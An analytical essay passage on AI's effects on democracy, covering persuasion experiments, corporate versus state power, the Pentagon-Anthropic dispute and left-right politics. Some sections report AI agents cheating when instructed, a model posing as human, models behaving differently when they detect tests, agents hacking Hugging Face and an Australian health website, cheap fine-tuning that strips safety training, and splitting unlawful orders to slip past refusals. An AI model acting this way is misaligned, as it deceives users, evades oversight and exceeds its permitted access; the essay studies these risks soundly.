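These effects would matter less if a good human campaigner could match them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI and several groups of people in 18,978 text conversations. The 6,923 people they tried to persuade did not learn whether their partner was human.

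| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The coaching did not significantly improve their results, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

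The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. The debaters had taken 95 seconds and written 54 words per reply, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. Under the new limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. This leaves open whether AI would win a spoken argument, because a person can say about 240 words in 95 seconds, several times as many as the debaters typed.

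The researchers also tested whether AI could persuade people to donate money. They gave each participant a £1 bonus and a chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. The human canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to a canvasser increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI increased it by 21 pence.

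Getting people to act on a political opinion may take different skills from changing that opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI could get people to sign petitions, but that its effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be unrelated. For example, a model that changes someone's mind about housing policy may not get them to vote.

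Most of the persuasion also wore off. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later. A party using AI would therefore do best to reach people shortly before they vote, or to keep talking to them, though nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

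### Limits on persuasion outside experiments

Participants in these experiments were paid to talk about politics, which most voters would rather avoid. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) measures how much this matters. In its two survey experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. In the first experiment, more than half of the chatbot's effect remained after five weeks.

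They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to chat. Of the 8,253 users who saw one, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans would gain about 57,000 votes. That could decide a close election only if enough of those votes were in closely contested areas.

Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs $48–74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertising. This probably makes AI look cheaper than it is, because they assumed that a video would keep only 1% of its experimental effect in the real world and that a chatbot would keep all of its effect. The typical expert they consulted thought a video would keep 14%, which would bring its cost down to about $7 per vote.

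A company that already runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to buy attention, though. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, and some ask about politics. The company could change its chatbot's answers for all its users at once. It could also influence people who had asked about something else. Jacob Teeny, a psychologist quoted by Science News, imagines a chatbot suggesting a recipe and adding that it is Kamala Harris's favourite dinner. Even if every party could use the best AI, its owner would still decide which positions it argued for.

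Opposing messages also limit AI persuasion. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters in a real campaign hear many competing arguments and can ignore any of them. No participant in these experiments heard rival AI models argue both sides of the same question. If two parties used equally good AI, many of the effects might cancel out, as the effects of rival advertisements do now. The danger therefore depends on whether a country still has real political competition, because a government that denied its opponents the use of AI would not have its messages offset in this way.

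*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), by the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, predicts that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, and that large, lasting changes in public opinion will remain difficult because most people will still follow little political news. This forecast fits Meta users' reluctance to chat better than it fits a future in which people ask one AI assistant about everything.

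Voters may also learn to resist. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a little teaching about AI helps. Knowing that the persuader is a machine doesn't seem to be enough. Chen and colleagues found the same effect whether they told participants they were talking to AI or to a human. People can't rely on spotting falsehoods either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

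### Whether AI would refuse to help someone seize power

Someone who can't win over the voters might ask AI to help them take power anyway. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, Claude must never help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the armed forces or the economy, whatever reasons or instructions it receives. In less extreme cases, it should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, remains accountable to courts, elections and the press, and is acting openly. Claude could therefore help a party write a manifesto but could not help it postpone an election indefinitely.

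OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which ranks OpenAI's basic rules above instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those above instructions from users. In the December 2025 version, OpenAI says it will not allow anyone to use its models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding civic participation. This covers much of what a would-be dictator might want, but the Spec gives less guidance than Anthropic's constitution on how to recognise an illegitimate claim to power.

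Experiments suggest that models can be more obedient than people. In studies published in *Nature* in 2025, Nils Köbis and colleagues asked human and AI agents to report results on someone else's behalf, sometimes with instructions to cheat for money. The AI agents usually cheated as instructed, while the human agents often refused. In persuasion experiments, an earlier version of Claude also complied when Chen and colleagues instructed it to present itself to participants as a human.

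Developers have also tested each other's models. In 2025 Anthropic posed as malicious users to test several OpenAI models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, including planning terrorist attacks, while the reasoning model o3 refused more often. Training can therefore make a model less obedient, but models from the same company can differ widely.

Those requests were much easier to recognise than most steps towards a coup. The elected leader in Forethought's scenario never has to ask for a dictatorship. One copy of a model might draft emergency regulations, another might rank civil servants by performance, and a third might plan police shifts for the day of a protest. Each request could be lawful, and no copy would necessarily see the other requests, whereas a clerk in the same ministry might hear about them from colleagues. Models also sometimes recognise that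 they are being tested, so they may refuse a request in a test but comply with it in real use.

Whoever trains a model can also train it to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that extra training on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid much of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Making a model more persuasive also takes few resources. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose the best of at least 12 possible replies from a small open model. This raised the small model's effect on opinion from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A developer's written rules therefore protect mainly against misuse by its customers and do little to restrain the people who control its training.

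### AI that helps citizens to agree

The best-known experiment on AI and democratic discussion used a Google DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported in *Science* on experiments with 5,734 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The machine drafted several statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them, and chose the one with the broadest predicted support. The members then criticised that statement, and the machine revised it.

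Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and found them clearer and fairer. Group members' views also moved closer together. The machine's revised statements gave weight to the minority's criticisms and did not simply reflect the majority's view. Results were similar in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

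No real decision depended on these agreements, however. If a council used the machine to decide where to build 500 houses, the people living next to the site would have a strong reason to reject the group's statement, and a property developer would have a reason to influence the machine. The participants also never spoke to one another, and the machine did not check whether what they wrote was true, so a group could agree on something false.

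AI might carry less risk when it only helps people phrase their own messages. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested rewordings, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The partners without the assistant rated the conversations as better, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express and promote their views. Policy positions did not change.

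In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), American Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that took on a party identity and a position on an issue they cared about. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied their expectations. Luettgau and colleagues (2026, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues) found that chatbots increased political knowledge as much as searching the internet did. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a handbook in which one team tests whether models can keep a consistent view of the arguments in a debate, as a mediator would have to.

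### Hall's case for political superintelligence

In *Building Political Superintelligence*, Andy Hall, a political economist at Stanford, argues that AI could do for understanding what the printing press did for information. He uses "political superintelligence" to mean tools that help citizens, representatives and institutions see what is going on, weigh their options and challenge the powerful. In research he cites, James Snyder and David Strömberg found that American voters with better local newspaper coverage knew more about their representatives, and that those representatives worked harder.

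Hall wants each citizen to have an AI delegate that would follow council meetings, claim unpaid benefits and suggest how to vote. This would reduce an old advantage of officials and lobbyists, who can spend all day on a question when most voters have only ten minutes for it.

His own tests show how far present models are from this. In Japan, models advised left-wing voters to support the Communist Party, apparently because they could read the party's website but few established newspapers. When he had AI recommend how to vote on shareholder proposals, its advice matched that of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse it, a weakness that someone drafting a referendum question could exploit. AI agents given dull, repetitive work were more likely to start complaining in Marxist terms, so a delegate might not keep its owner's political views for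 long. And when he asked a group of agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they achieved almost nothing.

Hall treats these as design problems that researchers can solve, and better models may well solve most of them. Ownership is a harder problem. If a citizen asked a delegate to file a complaint against the company that runs it, the company could change how the delegate behaved. Hall wants delegates to have something like a lawyer's duty to the client, with technical checks that would expose a breach. He also suggests that each company could agree to outside control if its competitors do the same. He concedes that companies currently have little reason to give up power, and he discloses that he earns consulting income from Meta.

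His newspaper example also depends on elections. Representatives worked harder for informed voters because those voters could remove them. If a state ignored election results, perfectly informed citizens would understand the situation better but would be unable to change it.

### Stronger models and slower institutions

If the trend in the 2025 persuasion study holds, a model trained with 100 times as much computing power as the largest then available would move opinion by roughly 3 points more. A single update to GPT-4o added 3.5 points, apparently without making the model larger. How developers train their models may therefore matter more than how large the models become. There may also be a limit to how far any argument can move people. But the trend describes single conversations, and AGI could write a party's programme, run its campaign and advise its voters every day for years.

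Institutions would also change during those years. Parties would copy successful methods, voters would come to trust some models and distrust others, and parliaments might restrict political chatbots. Institutions might also come to depend on AI. A council that used an AI mediator once could easily ignore its statement, but after ten years of using one for every decision, it might have no staff who could run a public meeting. An experiment that lasts a few weeks can't measure this dependence.

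Longer trials could answer some of these questions before AGI arrives. Researchers could run current models in a simulated ministry for several months, mix unlawful orders with routine ones, and split some of the unlawful ones into harmless-looking parts. If a model carried them out, a government would know not to let it run the police. If the model refused, the government would still have to repeat the trial after every update and have someone other than the minister decide whether the new version had passed.

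## Whether companies could displace governments

People who warn that AI companies could displace governments may mean that companies would influence governments, that governments would depend on companies, or that companies would govern in their place, and each claim needs different evidence. A minister who used one company's AI for every decision, and had no staff who could work without it, would depend on that company, and it might be unclear who was in charge.

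Influence is the easiest to show. A company has influence if officials make a different decision because the company wanted them to. Truthdig's *The CEO and the Spy* cites a New York Times report that a federal investigation into whether a Chinese spy was running a company stopped after the chip designer Nvidia intervened. If that is right, Nvidia had influence, but officials still made the decision and could have refused.

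A government depends on a company if it can't do part of its job without the company's product and would need a long time to replace that product. The best evidence of dependence is what happens when the company stops supplying the product or threatens to. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) quotes an executive of the software company Palantir, who said in 2021 that it aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". The quote is evidence of Palantir's ambition, but it doesn't establish whether the government could manage without the company.

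A company replaces a government only if it makes and enforces final decisions about people's lives, and the government can't overrule those decisions even if it tries. This is hard to establish without an open conflict, because a government doesn't find out whether a company would obey an order until it gives one.

### The company that governed India

Companies have governed before. In *Outsourcing Empire* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Phillips and J. C. Sharman use the term "company-states" for companies that hold powers of government, such as raising armies, running courts and collecting taxes. European rulers wanted distant trade and territory but couldn't organise or pay for them, so they gave these powers to merchants.

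The English East India Company began in 1600 with a royal charter and a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Later charters let it make war and run courts. It fortified its trading posts and hired Indian soldiers, at first mainly to protect its trade and fight its French rival. In 1757 about 3,000 of its troops under Robert Clive defeated the much larger army of the ruler of Bengal, one of whose generals had secretly agreed not to fight. Eight years later, the Mughal emperor granted the Company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The taxes paid for more soldiers, who conquered more land to tax. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of roughly 200,000 men.

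Parliament took control of the Company in stages. In 1772, after a severe famine in Bengal, the Company ran short of money and asked the British government for help. Parliament lent it £1.4 million in 1773, but also appointed a governor-general, set up a supreme court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India. From 1784 a board of ministers supervised how the Company governed India. Parliament ended its monopoly on most Indian trade in 1813 and the rest of its trading in 1833. After many of its soldiers rebelled in 1857, the Crown took over its territories and its army.

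The Company had replaced several Indian governments but never the British one. Its directors lived in London, its charter needed regular renewal, and it relied on the Royal Navy. This suggests that an AI company would find it easier to dominate a small foreign country than the country where it has its headquarters and data centres. But Parliament still took 85 years to bring the Company fully under its control, partly because many of its members owned shares in it. Indians gained no control over their rulers from the change, since they couldn't vote out the British government either.

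### Whether technology companies are already sovereign

In 2021 Ian Bremmer argued in *Foreign Affairs* that large technology companies "exercise a form of sovereignty" over digital space (quoted in The Week's *Is Big Tech its own country?*). He called this a technopolar world, in which companies compete with states to set the rules. By 2025 he thought the companies' power had spread to physical infrastructure, such as satellites and data centres.

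The main example in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* is the war in Ukraine. Elon Musk's company SpaceX kept the country online in 2022 with its Starlink satellites. Musk then refused to extend the service to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Governments also give companies some of the attention they usually give one another. According to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind before announcing in November 2026 that he would seek an agreement on AI among the G20 countries.

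The main reply is that states hold territory, courts and armed force. A social network can ban a user but can't imprison him. Chinese regulators halted the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing in November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, and its founder, Jack Ma, then largely disappeared from public view. The Irish government went to court to avoid receiving €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, which shows how much influence a company can have, but in 2024 the European Union's highest court ruled that Apple had to pay.

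Starlink is good evidence that a state can depend on a company, but weaker evidence that a company can be sovereign. Musk later said he would have obeyed an order from the American president, and in 2023 the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine. Ukraine had no such means of making him comply.

Dependence can also provoke governments to act. *Digital Disintegration* (2025), an article in the journal *International Organization*, describes leading AI companies' control of chips, computing power and models as "infrastructural power", a form of private authority outside state control. States have responded by restricting chip exports and banning foreign platforms. These measures split the digital world into blocs, but they also show that governments can still decide where companies may sell.

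Veitch, a legal scholar in Hong Kong, thinks this confidence in governments is misplaced. He argues that law can't hold autonomous AI to account, because it isn't a legal person and doesn't fear punishment. As governments build such AI into their work, he expects power to move to processes that even dictatorships can't control. But the law often makes owners pay for harm done by things that can't be guilty, such as dogs and factories. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) reports that a legal advocacy group has sued OpenAI over the attack under California's anti-hacking law. Veitch's argument is more convincing for AI that nobody can trace to an owner, or that does more harm than any owner could pay for.

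### Whether a company could outgrow the world

A company might not need to defeat any government if it produced more than the rest of the world combined. Suppose it starts with 1% of world output and doubles in size every year, while the rest of the world grows by 3% a year. If world output starts at 100, the company produces 2ⁿ after *n* years and the rest of the world produces 99 × 1.03ⁿ. The company passes half of world output after about seven years, when it produces 128 and the rest of the world produces 122.

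| Company's starting share | Company's yearly growth | Everyone else's yearly growth | Years until it passes half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 3% | 7 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 3% | 10 |
| 1% | 50% | 3% | 12 |
| 1% | 100% | 50% | 16 |
| 1% | 100% | 100% | Never |

In the first row, the company has only 7% of world output after three years but 35% after six, so a government that waited for it to look dominant would have little time left to act. Starting ten times smaller delays the company by only about three years. However, it never gets ahead if everyone else can copy its methods quickly enough to grow as fast.

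Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines a stronger version of this argument, in which growth speeds up. After AGI, a country could spend its output on more AI and robots, which would produce more output to spend. The largest economy would then grow fastest and pull further ahead. Forethought notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much.

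Even under this assumption, trade among other countries would limit the leading country. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, so the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. To escape this limit, the United States would have to produce more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is plausible, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would take the United States to about 70%.

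Copying is a more serious obstacle. American AI companies would earn the most by selling to foreign customers, such as German manufacturers with factories and workers of their own. German workers would then use American AI to learn how to build better robots in Germany. The American government would have to forbid many profitable sales to prevent this. Forethought concludes that a country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a determined effort to stop its technology from spreading.

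A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects much less copying, because if AI systems did all the sensitive research, there would be no employees to leak secrets and no jobs for human spies to take. The commenter argues that even a small country with a long enough lead could then outgrow the rest, unless other countries attacked it or stopped trading with it.

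A single company would have a harder task. Forethought imagines one that gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI and so controls nearly all the world's mental labour. It would still need factories, machines and robots, and the rest of the world has about $400 trillion worth. If the company starts with $1 trillion worth and has nine months before a rival catches up, its stock must double every month to overtake the rest of the world's, reaching $512 trillion after nine doublings. Forethought estimates that such equipment would double about once a year soon after AGI, as in the first row of the table. At that rate the company would need nearly nine years, even if the rest of the world's stock did not grow. Forethought later decided that the AI produced by an intelligence explosion might speed this up, and it calls the scenario unlikely but plausible.

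Governments would have several ways to stop such a company. They could tax it, though an ordinary tax on profits might not be enough. American companies can now deduct the full cost of most new equipment in the year they buy it, so a company that spent all its profits on machines might owe very little. A tax on computing power or robots would be harder to avoid.

A government could also seize the company's data centres, which can't move, unless the company had armed robots to defend them. The government could cut off their electricity or refuse permission to build more. Other countries control supplies the company needs. Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, which use machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, can make. Until the company could make its own chips and generate its own power, several governments could each stop its growth.

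All these remedies only work if the government acts in time. Forethought expects the company to lobby hard, fight in court and make officials rely on its services, so that they think stopping it would be too expensive. The more governments depend on companies, the easier they are for a company to replace.

### What companies earn and what states collect

No AI company is yet close to the 1% in the calculation, which would be more than $1 trillion a year. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, had revenue of just over $400 billion in 2025. The American federal government collected about $5.2 trillion that year, or 13 times as much. Revenue also overstates how much Alphabet can spend freely, because most of it goes on salaries, suppliers and other costs. Its profit was about $130 billion, similar to the yearly revenue of the Portuguese government.

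Newer companies can raise large sums before they earn them. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That is roughly what Britain spends on defence in a year. The share price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, but that figure reflects what investors think its future profits are worth, so Anthropic can't spend it as a government spends taxes.

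Anthropic has also promised much of its future income to others. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade and can't cancel about 80% of it. The part it can't cancel comes to more than $40 billion a year, which it must earn or borrow. Unlike a government, it can't raise taxes to cover this, so it has to persuade customers to pay.

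### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best recent test of whether governments can compel companies, or companies governments, is the dispute over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The government did much more than cancel a contract when it designated the company a supply chain risk. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March 2026 President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and banned defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military.

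That court ruled for Anthropic in August. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company, which violated its right to free speech. Her ruling left the armed forces free to choose another supplier but not to cut Anthropic off from unrelated customers, as Popular AI (2026) explains in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

The Pentagon had also relied on a 2018 law about the security of government supplies, and on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld its decision under that law, two to one. The 2018 law covers risks from any person, while the statute in Lin's case covers sabotage by an adversary. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority accepted that the Pentagon reasonably feared soldiers could die if Claude refused to cooperate during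 an operation. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 law required malicious intent.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

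Neither side could force the other to give in. Anthropic kept its limits and still attracted investors, though it says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. The armed forces used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after talks with the company collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That suggests they depended on it. In November the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said the armed forces were not using Claude for war. If he is right, the dependence lasted less than a year, probably because other companies had models that could replace Claude.

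In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argues that the armed forces can't plan properly if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The Pentagon also has a democratic argument, because voters elected the president and not Anthropic's managers. But one of the disputed limits protected those voters from government surveillance. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could now use the 2018 law against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way. A company that wants military contracts therefore has more reason to drop such restrictions.

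### Companies that ask for laws

Outside military work, the US government has mostly left American companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September 2026, the heads of six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It recommends internal controls during training and an outside auditor who would report to a committee. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said this committee would be each company's own board of directors. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports or can punish a company for breaking the accord. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are also planning their own standards body, which might decide how companies should report incidents.

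Governments can then be slow to learn of problems, even ones that affect them directly. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the website of Medicare, Australia's public health system. Görgen reports that OpenAI found out in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

Yet the companies say they want governments to regulate them. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory audits, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one, and government power to block training. He wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." The same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, notes that no new laws had followed the September accord.

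Companies that need to ask the government for a law haven't replaced it, but they could still use their influence to shape the rules. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture because only large developers could afford to comply. One test of the companies' influence is whether Congress passes anything they would dislike. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) lists several bills, including one that would make developers liable for reasonably foreseeable injuries and another that would ban AI from improving itself without human direction.

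After passing a law, a government would still have to enforce it. The American government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion that the Food and Drug Administration spends on overseeing drugs. The money Anthropic raised in November could run the centre for about 8,000 years at that budget. The centre's British counterpart gets about eight times as much, which is still a small fraction of what the companies spend.

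### Governments that already have the power to compel

The European Union has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue for breaking its AI Act. For a company with Alphabet's 2025 revenue, that would be about $12 billion. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. But it might hesitate to use these powers if a developer refused to comply and threatened to leave, and European hospitals and tax offices couldn't work without that developer's model.

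American states have acted while Congress has not. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than Alphabet's revenue for a minute and a half. An expert report commissioned by the governor, Gavin Newsom, proposes also letting the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model. The Federal Trade Commission has opened an inquiry into the leading developers and can compel them to hand over documents.

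Local councils may have the most immediate power, because every data centre needs land. In August 2025 the city of St Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a proposed one. A company can usually build somewhere else, so a few local bans won't stop it. A national ban would be much harder to escape. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pass one.

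### Proposals for public ownership

Some politicians want the state to own part of the companies as well as regulate them. Trump said in an interview that the government "might" take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. The deals would be modeled on the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, which gave it no board seat. OpenAI has reportedly discussed offering a 5% stake. At the $1.4 trillion valuation it is seeking, that would be worth $70 billion, or roughly $200 for each American.

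Sanders proposes that the public should own half of the major AI companies through a $7 trillion fund that would pay everyone in the United States $1,000 a year, according to Head Topics' *Global AI Regulation and Control Measures Under Scrutiny*. Paying about 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, so the fund would have to earn nearly 5% annually. Sanders also wants to use the shares to block decisions that harm the public.

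The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) that private owners shouldn't control something as dangerous as a weapon of mass destruction. Supporters of free markets object. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), notes that calls for political control have followed every major technological revolution. Buying the companies outright would also cost trillions of dollars at current prices, because the American constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes.

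A president would probably need Congress to agree as well. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so, and he gave them back. The case shows that a government can take over an industry quickly and that courts can stop it.

In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim mentions partial ownership through non-voting shares, which would pay citizens part of the profits, or a "golden share", which would let a government veto decisions that threaten public safety. Non-voting shares would give citizens no control over the company, while a golden share would provide control without the cost of buying it. But a president who held the veto alone could also use it to stop a company from refusing an improper request. A legislature or an independent public body could be slower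 to use the veto, but would be less likely to abuse it.

Nationalisation would give the state control of the companies, but it would not necessarily help citizens. In 1858 the British Crown took over the rule of India from the East India Company without giving Indians control of their government, which shows that public ownership does not guarantee public control.

### A merger of state and company power

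Bremmer now thinks that state and company power are merging, with technology leaders in charge of much of the American version and the Communist Party in charge of the Chinese one. He no longer expects either side to win outright. Bradford (2026), in *How Technology Is Reshaping the World Order*, similarly describes companies that pursue their own profits while serving as important assets for governments. In early 2025, Carvalho predicted an alliance between AI companies and the security state, which also fits this pattern.

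Companies want contracts, electricity and protection from lawsuits, while governments want technology they can't build themselves. Truthdig argues that the American government also gets companies to do things that the constitution forbids it to do directly. The government can't search people's private data without a warrant, for example, but a company may hand the data over, especially if it fears losing a contract.

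The idea of a merger fits the United States in 2026 better than a simple victory for companies or the state, but it doesn't settle which side has more power. Musk spent heavily to help elect Trump and in 2025 gained wide authority over federal agencies, but that authority came from an elected president who could withdraw it. Musk left the government at the end of May. A few days later the two men quarrelled in public, and Trump threatened to cancel the contracts of Musk's companies. By September 2026 Musk was back at the White House for the signing of the accord.

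So far the American government has been able to hurt any one company faster than that company could hurt the government. That advantage depends on having other suppliers, and the government would have none if one company had the only AGI. A president who merged the leading companies into one national project would give up the protection of having other suppliers, unless he was sure of controlling the project.

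Some conflict between companies and the state is useful to citizens. Judge Lin could rule on the government's actions because Anthropic was willing to sue. A company that shared its profits and its aims with the president would have had no reason to sue.

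## Whether left-right politics is holding: surveys and the 2026 elections

In a democracy, citizens influence conflicts between companies and the state mostly by choosing between parties, and most parties still place themselves on a left-right scale. The terms date from the French National Assembly of 1789, where supporters of a strong royal veto sat on the president's right and opponents on his left. The dispute between left and right over redistribution came later.

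### How workers and owners came to divide politics

In 1967 the political scientists Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced Western European parties to four social conflicts, which they called cleavages. The building of nation states set capitals against outlying regions, and governments against churches that wanted to keep control of schools. Industrialisation set landowners against manufacturers and workers against owners. The conflict between workers and owners produced a socialist or labour party almost everywhere, while the other three varied widely between countries. They noticed that, with few exceptions, the party systems of the 1960s still reflected the conflicts of the 1920s.

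Stefano Bartolini and Peter Mair argued in 1990 that a conflict of interest becomes a cleavage only when the people on each side also see themselves as a group and have organisations that act for them. British coal miners, for example, did the same work, lived in the same villages and had a union that helped to fund the Labour Party. People living on government payments after AGI would have similar incomes but no shared workplace, so they might find it harder to organise.

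The link between class and party had weakened long before AI mattered. Amory Gethin, Clara Martínez-Toledano and Thomas Piketty studied voting in 21 Western democracies from 1948 to 2020. In the 1950s, voters with little education and voters with low incomes both leaned left. By the 2010s, highly educated voters leaned left, while the richest still leaned right. Many left-wing parties therefore now rely on graduates such as teachers and civil servants. AGI could do their desk work before robots could replace builders.

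### What would remain if few people worked

If most income went to the owners of AI, voters would have more reason to argue about redistribution. In a model that Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard published in 1981, the voter with the median income decides the tax rate. Suppose everyone pays the same rate and the government shares the revenue equally. Suppose also that taxes discourage production, so that a 30% rate reduces total income by 4.5% and a 90% rate reduces it by 40.5%.

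A median voter who earns 70 when the average is 100 does best with a tax of 30%, which raises her income by 4.5 to 74.5. If AI takes her job and leaves her with 10, she does best with a tax of 90%, which raises her income by 40.5 to 50.5.

But if nearly everyone wanted high taxes on AI, a party that opposed them would keep losing. It would probably come to accept them, much as Britain's Conservatives accepted the National Health Service in the 1950s. Left and right might then agree on a question that had divided them for a century, and fight elections over a different one.

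### What could replace it

The left-right division might survive as a sharper fight over ownership. Parties would argue less about income tax and more about whether the public should own the AI companies, as Bernie Sanders proposes. Many Americans own a few shares through their pensions, but the richest tenth own nearly 90% of all shares, so most voters would probably gain more from public ownership than they would lose as investors.

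Politics could also divide populists, who claim to speak for ordinary people against a corrupt elite, from defenders of courts, experts and independent agencies. If a health ministry used AI to decide who got an operation, populists could attack the ministry and its AI supplier as parts of the same elite. Their opponents might defend the system because it saved lives.

A third possibility is that voters divide over whether to restrict AI or speed it up, which would split existing parties. A trade unionist and a conservative churchgoer might both want a ban, while an investor and the parent of a sick child might both want faster progress.

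Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, argues that right-wing frameworks suit a world with AGI better than left-wing ones. The left generally treats large inequalities as a problem to reduce, but redistribution can only narrow income gaps and can't make a person as capable as a superintelligent machine. Conservatives have thought more about how unequal parties can live together well, for example through a parent's duty to a child or an officer's duty to his soldiers.

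Liberals answer that equal rights never depended on equal ability. Thomas Jefferson, though he owned slaves, wrote in 1809 that Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him lord of other people or their property. Besides redistribution, liberals can offer the separation of powers, which exists to protect people from someone stronger than they are.

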